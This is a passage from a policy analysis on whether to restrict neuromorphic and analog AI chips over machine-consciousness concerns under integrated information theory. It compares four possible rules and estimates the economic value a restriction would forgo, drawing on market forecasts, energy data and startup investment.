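No one seems to have calculated what IIT implies for TrueNorth, Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2 or Akida. Marshall and colleagues' conclusion applies only to conventional computers.

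Digital spiking chips can arguably be treated as ordinary computers, because each core resembles a small one. A single circuit updates the core's neurons one after another, so two neurons on the same core never act on each other directly. But no central processor connects the cores, and if each core counted as one unit, TrueNorth would be a network of 4,096 units with plenty of feedback.

IIT lets an analyst treat a group of components as one unit, but only if the group is itself integrated. Otherwise, as Marshall and colleagues point out, one could build an integrated whole out of parts that lack integration. If a TrueNorth core breaks up internally, as the 117-unit computer did, it can't count as one unit, and the chip probably has no large complex. This result seems likelier, but that judgment relies on an analogy with one tiny computer.

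If cores do count as units, ordinary AI hardware might be suspect too, and there would be much less reason to single out spiking chips. A large GPU has more than a hundred processor blocks, and a data centre may connect thousands of GPUs that repeatedly exchange results.

Digital logic is no guarantee of a low Φ, either. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, studied a ring of on-off units. At each step, a unit looks at itself and its next two neighbours, and turns on if an odd number of the three are on. Mayeux proved that, for any ring of at least eight units whose number isn't a multiple of three, the whole ring is more integrated than any part of it and therefore forms a complex. When all N units are on, its Φ is at least

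2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2^(−N) / (2N) − 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 20 units this is 2³⁰/40 − 1, or about 27 million. For 40 units it is about 2 × 10⁴⁶.

This weakens one argument for the safety of digital computers, Tononi and Koch's point that these computers are sparsely connected. Mayeux's ring is sparsely connected too, yet it forms an integrated whole. Being digital and sparsely connected is therefore not enough to establish that a chip is safe. The result doesn't show that a real version of the ring would be conscious, because the proof is about abstract units, and an IIT analysis of an actual circuit would have to cover its transistors and clock.

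Some hardware is hard to classify. *Scalable neuromorphic computing from autonomous spiking dynamics in a clockless reconfigurable chip* (2026) describes spiking networks built on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), ordinary digital chips whose connections the user can change. The networks have no clock, and their timing depends on how quickly the transistors respond, so they behave partly like analog circuits. On a machine-learning task, they performed about as well as leading analog neuromorphic hardware. A customer could therefore buy a digital chip and configure it to work much more like BrainScaleS.

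### Why nobody can measure Φ in a chip

A legal limit on Φ itself would avoid these arguments about categories, but no one could enforce it. Mayeux says that Φ can in practice be calculated exactly only for systems of up to about a dozen units. Twelve on-off units have 4,096 possible joint states, while the 512 neurons on a BrainScaleS chip would have about 10¹⁵⁴, even if each were only on or off. The calculation must also compare different groups of units and the ways of cutting each group apart. The 117-unit computer was an exception because its bottlenecks allowed shortcuts.

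More computing power would not solve the whole problem. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) argue in *Integrated information theory* that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems, and say that no one has computed it for such a system. The result depends on how an analyst divides the system into components, how long a time step lasts and what counts as a component's state. Under IIT, the analyst should use whichever choices give the most integration, but finding them means comparing a vast number of possibilities. Analog chips are especially difficult because the standard calculations use on-off units that change in steps, while a BrainScaleS neuron's voltage changes continuously.

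Chips have one advantage over brains. Marshall and colleagues note that researchers can work out from a chip's design how each part responds to the others, without measuring it. They propose to sample possible states and cuts, estimate integration with a margin of error, and check the method on networks small enough for exact calculation. The plan is sensible, but a network of a dozen units is much smaller than the networks of hundreds where the estimates would be needed. Mayeux warns that designs whose Φ grows at very different rates can look almost the same at sizes small enough to calculate.

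Simpler measures of integration exist, but Barrett and colleagues call them proxies rather than approximations of Φ. They also argue that a higher Φ need not mean more consciousness, and would prefer several measures to a single number. Mayeux's ring is a reason to consider this, because a simple limit on Φ might apply to its 40 simple logic units before it applied to any AI system.

### Four possible rules

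A regulator would therefore have to use something easier to observe than Φ. The table compares four options.

The first restriction bans any chip that its maker describes as neuromorphic. The ban on analog computing applies to chips that run AI models with analog circuits. The feedback ban applies when more than 500 circuits act on one another in loops, but it doesn't count processors that update stored numbers in turn. The licensing rule requires a licence for research on neuromorphic hardware. It also bars commercial systems with more than 100 million neurons, somewhat more than a mouse has, but doesn't restrict smaller products.

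| Hardware | "Neuromorphic" ban | Analog ban | Feedback ban | Licensing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainChip's Akida | Covered | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed in small products |
| IBM's TrueNorth | Covered | Allowed | Allowed | Research licence |
| Intel's Loihi 2 and Hala Point | Covered | Allowed | Allowed | Research licence |
| Sparxity's SpiNNaker2 systems | Covered | Allowed | Allowed | Research licence; large commercial systems barred |
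| SynSense's Speck | Covered | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed in small products |
| Mythic, EnCharge, TetraMem and Sagence | Depends on marketing | Covered | Allowed | Allowed |
| Innatera's Pulsar | Covered | Covered | Depends on the size of its loops | Allowed in small products |
| SynSense's DYNAP-SE | Covered | Covered | Covered | Research licence |
| Heidelberg's BrainScaleS | Covered | Covered | Covered | Research licence |
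| Nvidia's GPUs | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A ban on "neuromorphic" chips would be the easiest restriction to write and also to evade. BrainChip already sells Sequora as an efficient digital AI processor, and other companies could drop the word from their marketing without changing their chips. The ban might also cover Prophesee's event-based cameras, even though each pixel works independently.

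A ban on analog computing is harder to evade, because an inspector could find the analog arrays and converters in the design files a company sends to the factory. The law would have to define "computing" carefully, since every phone has analog circuits for its radio and microphone. The ban's main flaw is that it would stop Mythic and EnCharge, whose one-way arrays give little cause for concern under IIT, while allowing a digital version of Mayeux's ring.

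The feedback ban fits the theory best but is the hardest to draft. It needs a minimum size because even an ordinary memory cell usually contains two small circuits that feed into each other. It also has to exclude conventional processors, or it would cover data centres full of GPUs. That exclusion would also exempt TrueNorth and Loihi 2, so the drafters would have to take a position on the unsettled question about digital spiking chips.

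There is also no obvious place to set the limit. With a limit of 500 circuits, the ban would cover a single BrainScaleS chip, which has 512 neurons. With a limit of 100,000, it would exempt that chip and DYNAP-SE, which has about a thousand neurons, but it would still cover the first BrainScaleS machine, whose wafers each held almost 200,000. Both limits would allow a 40-unit ring with an enormous Φ.

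Inspectors would need to see the circuit design, because tests from outside can't reveal the wiring. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three small systems that could each operate a tollbooth that opens after eight coins. They go through matching sequences of overall states, but differ in their internal connections and in the causal structure that IIT identifies with experience. A computer can quickly search a design for loops, even in a very large circuit. For BrainScaleS or an FPGA, the inspector would also need to know which connections the user had switched on.

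A restriction could exempt AI hardware whose maker can show that signals travel only one way. This would make inspection easier and offer some protection if IIT is wrong in its details. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, argues that ruling out consciousness under one theory is not enough, partly because IIT itself has several interpretations. Hoel proposes designing AI systems to be poor candidates for consciousness under as many theories as possible, for example by making them more like one-way networks or lookup tables, which match each input to a stored answer. But in Hoel's view, researchers still have to establish that no one-way network could support a unified experience. The exemption would also do little for makers of neuromorphic chips that need feedback to work.

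A mistaken restriction would do less harm under licensing, because research continues and small products stay on sale. Marshall and colleagues could also study BrainScaleS, and their work could show whether there is anything to restrict. The rule still needs a definition of neuromorphic hardware, and large systems may be hard to find. Hala Point is well over the limit but no bigger than a microwave oven, so inspectors would have to track chip sales rather than look for big buildings.

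## How much economic value would a restriction forgo?

At present, a ban on every analog and neuromorphic chip would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and a ban on chips with dense physical feedback at most a few million. The future loss could be much larger. A rough calculation gives an expected loss of $19 million to $14 billion a year in the 2030s. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows how likely these chips are to beat digital ones. Published market forecasts don't help much, because many seem to count products that no sensible rule would cover.

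### The loss today

Known sales are tiny. BrainChip earned $1.9 million in 2025, and Sparxity's largest known order was worth several million. Mythic, EnCharge, Innatera and SynSense don't publish their revenue. If all the companies a broad rule would cover sell a combined $50 million of chips and systems a year, which is probably an overestimate, their annual sales are about what Cerebras earns in three weeks.

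A feedback ban, the narrowest of the earlier options, would cover hardly any of those sales. Apart from a few research chips, it might apply only to Innatera's Pulsar. The covered sales are probably below $5 million a year, unless Pulsar is selling much better than anyone has reported.

Most customers would lose only part of what they now spend, because they could buy something else. In the earlier example of the camera maker, the loss was a fifth of the banned sales. At that rate, a broad rule would cost customers about $10 million a year. The fraction could well be lower, since Syntiant's digital chips already detect sounds using very little power and many buyers of the restricted chips are still testing them.

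For a few users, the loss could be much larger than the price of the chip. Suppose 10,000 people with epilepsy wore Onsor's glasses, and each got $500 a year of benefit that no permitted chip could provide. Their total loss would be $5 million a year, more than twice BrainChip's 2025 revenue. But Onsor could probably redesign the glasses around another low-power chip.

Research may account for most of the present loss. If public bodies worldwide spend $50 million a year on work with these chips, and the results are worth twice as much as what the same scientists would otherwise produce, a ban that included research would cost another $50 million a year. Licensing research instead of banning it would avoid nearly all of that loss, leaving only the cost of the paperwork.

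The present loss is arguably even smaller, because making these chips uses engineers and money that could go to other work. BrainChip (2026) reported operating expenses of $13.6 million for the first half of the year and a gross profit of less than $1 million. If only its current sales mattered, society would be better off with its engineers working elsewhere. But its shareholders are paying for the chance of much larger sales later, so most of the value at stake is in the future.

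### Why the market forecasts are so much larger

Someone looking up the size of this industry would get a very different impression. Grand View Research's *Neuromorphic Computing Market* (2025) values the market at $5.28 billion in 2023 and forecasts $20.27 billion for 2030, with growth of 19.9% a year from 2024. Working backwards from 2030 gives

$20.27 billion / 1.199⁶ ≈ $6.8 billion

for 2024. BrainChip earned $0.4 million that year, or about 0.006% of the total. A hundred companies each earning ten times as much as BrainChip would still account for only 6% of it.

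The market estimate must therefore include something else. An earlier edition from Grand View Research covers hardware, software and services, and attributes 58% of 2022 revenue to consumer electronics. Based on the growth rate in that edition, that share comes to about $2.5 billion. No neuromorphic chip is known to have been in a mass-market phone, watch or television in 2022. Neither edition lists BrainChip, but the companies Grand View profiles include Samsung and Qualcomm, which sell enormous numbers of ordinary phone chips with digital AI accelerators. If Grand View counted even a small share of those chips, the total could easily reach billions of dollars.

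There are other reasons to distrust the figure. The forecast for 2030 barely changed between the earlier and later editions, from $20,272.1 million to $20,272.3 million, while BrainChip's annual revenue fell from $5.1 million to $0.4 million. The later edition also says Intel's Loihi chip has 128 million neurons, when even the newer Loihi 2 has about a million.

Other firms' estimates are much lower than Grand View's. MarketsandMarkets' *Neuromorphic Computing Market* gives $20.9 million for 2023, about 1/250 of Grand View's figure. The report seller GII lists a study that puts the same year at $1.91 billion, and another GII listing gives $381 million.

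| Forecast | Market in 2023 | Market in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Grand View Research | $5,277 million | $20,272 million |
| GII, higher listing | $1,910 million | $9,090 million |
| GII, lower listing | $381 million | $1,483 million |
| MarketsandMarkets | $20.9 million | $1,325 million |

Estimates for 2025 are no closer together. Knowledge Sourcing Intelligence puts the market at $170 million and Meticulous Research at $6.4 billion. These firms can't be measuring the same thing. The higher GII listing includes BrainChip, Mythic and Syntiant, but also MediaTek, Toshiba and the memory maker SK Hynix. That suggests a very loose definition of the market, although the study may not have counted all of each company's sales.

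MarketsandMarkets's estimates come closest to the sales that companies have reported, but the firm has a poor record of forecasting growth. It once forecast that the market would grow 89% a year, from $22.7 million in 2021 to $550.6 million in 2026, which implied about $81 million in 2023. It later put the 2023 market at $20.9 million, less than its 2021 figure. It then forecast growth of almost 90% a year again, from a lower base, which implies about $103 million in 2026.

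Writers outside the firms that sell such numbers also use them. Kudithipudi (2025), a scientific review of the field, cites a forecast of $556.6 million for neuromorphic chips by 2026. Chowdhry (2025), in *BrainChip*, quotes Grand View's $20.27 billion to describe the market that BrainChip was raising $25 million to pursue. A legislator who took $20.27 billion as the cost of a ban would be using a figure more than a hundred times today's sales, which are themselves higher than the value a ban would forgo.

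The big forecasts could become relevant if a law defined neuromorphic hardware as loosely as some of these studies seem to. Such a law might cover ordinary phone processors, and it would then cost billions. That risk is a reason to draft the definition carefully, but it isn't evidence about the value of brain-like chips.

### A formula for the future loss

The expected future loss is the product of four numbers:

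expected annual loss = p × s × r × S

where p is the probability that the restricted chips succeed, s is the share of AI computing that would then switch to them, r is the fraction of the cost that each switch would save, and S is total annual spending on AI computing. "Succeed" has to mean beating the best permitted chips of the time, including digital in-memory ones.

Spending is the best documented of the four. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the largest technology companies made more than $400 billion of capital investments in 2025 and were likely to invest 75% more in 2026, or over $700 billion. Because that money also pays for land, buildings and power equipment, the low case below assumes that half of it, $350 billion, goes on AI hardware. The high case assumes that hardware spending doubles to $700 billion by the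 2030s.

The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports a newer estimate of about 1,000 TWh. If AI uses half of the 950 TWh and electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour, AI's electricity bill is $38 billion a year. If it uses three-quarters of 1,000 TWh at $100, the bill is $75 billion. With electricity included, total spending is $388 billion in the low case and $775 billion in the high case.

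In both cases electricity is only about a tenth of the total. This matters because lower energy use is the main benefit that analog and neuromorphic companies promise. If a complete analog system used a third of the energy and cost the same to buy, it would save two-thirds of the electricity bill, or about 6.5% of all spending on the work it took over. The low case reduces this to 5% to allow for retraining models and rewriting software.

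Much larger efficiency gains would add relatively little to the savings. A threefold improvement saves 67% of the electricity and a hundredfold improvement saves 99%, only about half as much again. To save much more, the chips would also have to be cheaper. The high case assumes they use a sixth of the energy and the hardware costs 25% less, for a total saving of about 30%. Mythic's first chip was cheap to make, so lower hardware costs are possible, but the company has yet to show them in a data centre.

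The other two inputs, the restricted chips' chance of success and their share of AI computing if they succeed, are judgements. The low case uses 2% and 5%, based on the commercial record so far and the companies that switched to digital designs. The high case uses 20% and 30%, because analog multiplication saves a great deal of energy and better-funded teams are now trying to build whole systems around this and related ideas.

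| Input | Low case | High case | Expected loss with only this input raised from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 2% | 20% | $194 million a year |
| Share of AI computing that switches | 5% | 30% | $116 million a year |
| Saving on the computing that switches | 5% | 30% | $116 million a year |
| Total spending | $388 billion | $775 billion | $39 million a year |
| All four together | $19 million a year | $14 billion a year | |

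The two results differ by a factor of more than 700. The probability of success contributes the most, a factor of ten, while total spending contributes only a factor of two. Better forecasts of data-centre growth would therefore do little to narrow the estimate of what a restriction would cost. An independent test of a complete analog system running a popular model would narrow it far more, because it would provide evidence about the probability, the share and the saving.

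Neither result is a prediction. In the high case, there is an 80% chance that the loss is zero and a 20% chance that it is about $70 billion a year.

The formula leaves out edge devices, where these chips look strongest at present. Suppose manufacturers sell 2 billion devices with AI chips a year, a fifth of them would use restricted chips, and each buyer of those devices gains $2. The total gain would be $800 million a year, or $160 million after allowing for a 20% chance that this happens. This is well above the low case for data centres but adds little to the high one.

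The estimate also leaves out pollution. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) attributes the projected rise mainly to AI's energy needs. The IEA projects about 350 million tonnes of emissions from data centres in 2035. If AI accounted for three-quarters of those emissions and each tonne did $100 of damage, the high case would rise by about $1.3 billion a year.

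Finally, the formula counts savings only on computing that people would buy anyway. Cheaper computing would also lead people to use more of it, and some of the new uses would be valuable. The omitted value is small when the saving is 5% and becomes serious only near the top of the range.

### When power is scarce

An efficient chip may be worth more than it saves on electricity bills. If a data-centre owner can't get a bigger grid connection, a chip that does the same work with a third of the energy lets them fit up to three times as much computing into the same site.

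A megawatt used all year costs about $0.7 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. Suppose the computing it powers earns $2 million a year after all costs, including hardware and electricity. If the owner can't get more power, saving a megawatt is worth $2.7 million a year, nearly four times the electricity bill. At that value, cutting energy use to a third would save the equivalent of about a quarter of total spending in the low case, compared with 6.5% at the electricity price.

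Power is scarce now. PitchBook (2025), an investment research firm, considers power generation the main limit on the revenue growth of AI hardware and data-centre companies through 2030. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks, with delays measured in years. In *Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung Catalyst* (Goldman, 2026), Faris Sbahi, who runs the start-up, predicts that data centres will hit an "energy wall" around 2030.

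But the restricted chips may arrive too late to ease electricity shortages. Mythic's Vanguard is due in 2027, and a data-centre operator would want to test it before ordering thousands. By the time analog chips could take a large share of the work, companies will have had years to build power plants and transmission lines. The shortages would have to last well into the 2030s to justify the higher value.

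Besides power, the IEA lists memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins several pieces of silicon in one unit, as bottlenecks. It expects a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Mythic's chips could ease that shortage if they could hold large models, but the EN100 would still need separate memory.

Digital computing is also getting more efficient. The IEA reports that improvements in software and hardware have cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a threefold saving equals less than six months of progress. An analog chip's advantage could last longer than that, because some software improvements would make it more efficient too, but many are written first for GPUs and some would take a lot of work to adapt.

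### What the new investment reveals

Investors have recently put large sums into unconventional AI hardware, including $125 million into Mythic. SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos backs $475M seed round for chip startup Unconventional AI* (2025) reports that Unconventional AI launched with $475 million in seed funding at a valuation of $4.5 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed and Andreessen Horowitz. According to the technology site i-SCOOP, the company was two months old at the time and had no product or silicon, and no public plan for either.

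The valuation is only weak evidence about the chance of success. Suppose investors want a return of 20% a year for eight years. Their $4.5 billion would have to become about $19 billion on average. To expect that, they need to believe the company has a 19% chance of success if success would make it worth $100 billion, or a 2% chance if success would make it worth $1 trillion. These are almost exactly the high and low probabilities in the table, so we can't use the valuation to decide which is nearer the truth.

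A company can also succeed even if its original idea fails. Andreessen Horowitz gave the team as a major reason for investing in Unconventional AI, whose chief executive, Naveen Rao, had already sold one AI company to Intel and another to Databricks. Such a team might do well with a digital chip if the analog one failed, as Fractile's investors seem to expect Fractile to do. In October 2026, Unconventional AI was reported to be buying another chip start-up (Nellis, 2026, *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*), so it isn't relying only on technology invented in-house.

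Investors also care about profits, which can be much larger or smaller than the benefit to society. If Unconventional AI took $50 billion of annual sales from Nvidia with chips that were 5% better, Unconventional's shareholders would become extremely rich, while users would gain about $2.5 billion a year. Andreessen Horowitz argues that a new chip must be much more than 5% better to compete with Nvidia's hardware and software. If so, success would probably bring users a large benefit, but it is also less likely.

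Normal Computing's funding is weaker evidence, because someone could have invested for its software alone and thought its chip would probably fail. Goldman reports that the company raised $50 million in March 2026, in a round led by Samsung Catalyst, but it plans to spend this mainly on software that helps other companies design ordinary chips. According to Sbahi, more than half of the ten largest semiconductor companies already use that software. Normal's own "thermodynamic" chip, which uses the natural randomness of physical systems to compute, has reached the tape-out of a prototype. Goldman also says that developing a modern AI chip can cost more than $500 million, over ten times what Normal raised.

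Extropic has published more about its technology. Its Z1 chip consists of "p-bits", circuits that switch randomly between 0 and 1, with odds that depend on the p-bits they connect to. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) describes a way to run models similar to transformers on this hardware. The chip's output is random, so the system averages many readings to get an ordinary number. If a p-bit spends 70% of its time at 1, 100 independent readings measure that figure to within about 5 percentage points, and 10,000 measure it to within half a point.

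Extropic reports that its chip is more than 100 times as energy-efficient as GPUs for these models. But the models were designed for the chip, so customers couldn't simply move an existing chatbot onto it. Extropic also plans to use the Z1 alongside GPUs, which would limit the overall saving. If the Z1 took over work that now uses 80% of the energy and did it with a hundredth as much, the GPUs would still use the other 20%, so the whole system would be just under five times as efficient.

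### A narrow rule could cost more later

A feedback ban would cost almost nothing today, but it might well cover Extropic's newer design. Each p-bit has 16 adjustable connections, and Extropic draws on the Boltzmann machine, an old type of network in which connected units influence each other in both directions. A large chip of this kind would have many physical circuits acting on one another in loops. It would also have real randomness, which recent versions of IIT require as well.

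Unconventional AI has introduced a set of models based on oscillators, which are systems that repeat a regular cycle (Deutscher 2026, *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series*). Physical oscillators compute by changing one another's rhythms until they settle into a pattern. If the company builds its chips this way, a feedback ban would probably cover them too.

Today's sales are therefore a poor guide to the future cost of a narrow rule, though nobody has calculated Φ for either chip, and it may not be high. If a quarter of the expected value in the high case came from designs with dense physical feedback, the rule would forgo $3.5 billion a year. A regulator could reduce this loss by setting the size limit well above 500 circuits or by licensing such chips instead of banning them.

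### Technologies that paid off late

If useful technologies often take decades to succeed, the commercial record so far would be a bad reason to dismiss analog and neuromorphic chips. Neural networks took decades, as Hooker argues, and so did solar cells. Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon cell in 1954, but solar power remained too expensive for most electricity grids for more than half a century. Meanwhile, manufacturers sold cells for uses where the alternatives were worse, such as satellites and remote buildings, and slowly reduced the cost.

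Edge devices could do the same for analog chips. A company might first sell them for image sensors and hearing aids, use the income to improve its converters and memory cells, and then move to larger machines. Banning the small products would cut off this route, even if the products were worth little. An exemption for small devices therefore protects future value beyond their current sales.

The solar cell shows that a late success is possible but not how likely it is, because successes are famous and therefore easy to find. Magnetic bubble memory, which stored data in tiny magnetised regions of a thin film, attracted heavy investment in the 1970s. Most companies had abandoned it by the mid-1980s because hard disks and memory chips kept getting better and cheaper. Funding it for another thirty years would have wasted money. Analog AI chips also face competitors that keep improving.

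### What a temporary rule would cost

A restriction could be lifted later, which would recover part of the value. Suppose the restricted chips would have produced benefits for ten years, starting ten years from now, before digital chips caught up. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the expected benefits are worth $92 million today in the low case and $66 billion in the high case.

A five-year ban would cost 22% of that value if it delayed everything by five years. It would cost 56% if digital chips still caught up on the original date, because the restricted chips would then lose the first five of their ten useful years. The ban could therefore cost between $14 billion and $37 billion in the high case, while in the low case it would cost between $20 million and $52 million.

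These figures assume that the government lifts the ban on time and that the technology is still available then. A complete ban makes both less likely. A regulator might promise to reconsider after a breakthrough, but the ban would forbid the research that could produce one. It would also be harder to show that the chips were harmless, because researchers such as Marshall and colleagues would have fewer machines to study.

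A restriction would also erode skills. Engineers learn much of what they know about calibrating analog arrays and compensating for drifting memory cells by building chips and seeing what goes wrong. The teams are small, and after ten years some of their members would have retired or changed careers. But much of this knowledge would survive in other industries, because phones need analog radio circuits, sensors need converters, and flash-memory makers have to understand how their cells age. Researchers could also keep simulating spiking networks on GPUs. A restart would be slow and expensive, but it could build on what these industries and researchers still knew.

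Investors might be harder to bring back than engineers. A start-up that needs eight years to develop and sell a chip has to convince them that the chip will still be legal by then. Even a short ban, or a credible threat of one, would make the investment riskier. So a permanent rule that clearly exempts research and small products might do less damage than a broad ban meant to last only five years.

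If only one country imposed the rule, much of the work would move abroad, since the companies and laboratories are already spread across the United States, Europe, Australia and China. The world would then lose much less than the calculation suggests, because the chips would still exist and the restricting country could buy them after lifting its rule. That country would lose jobs and expertise in the meantime, and a foreign government might not let it buy the best chips. The rule would also prevent much less of whatever suffering it was aimed at. An agreement among the main chipmaking countries would avoid that problem, but it would put more of the option value at risk, and undoing it would require several governments to agree.
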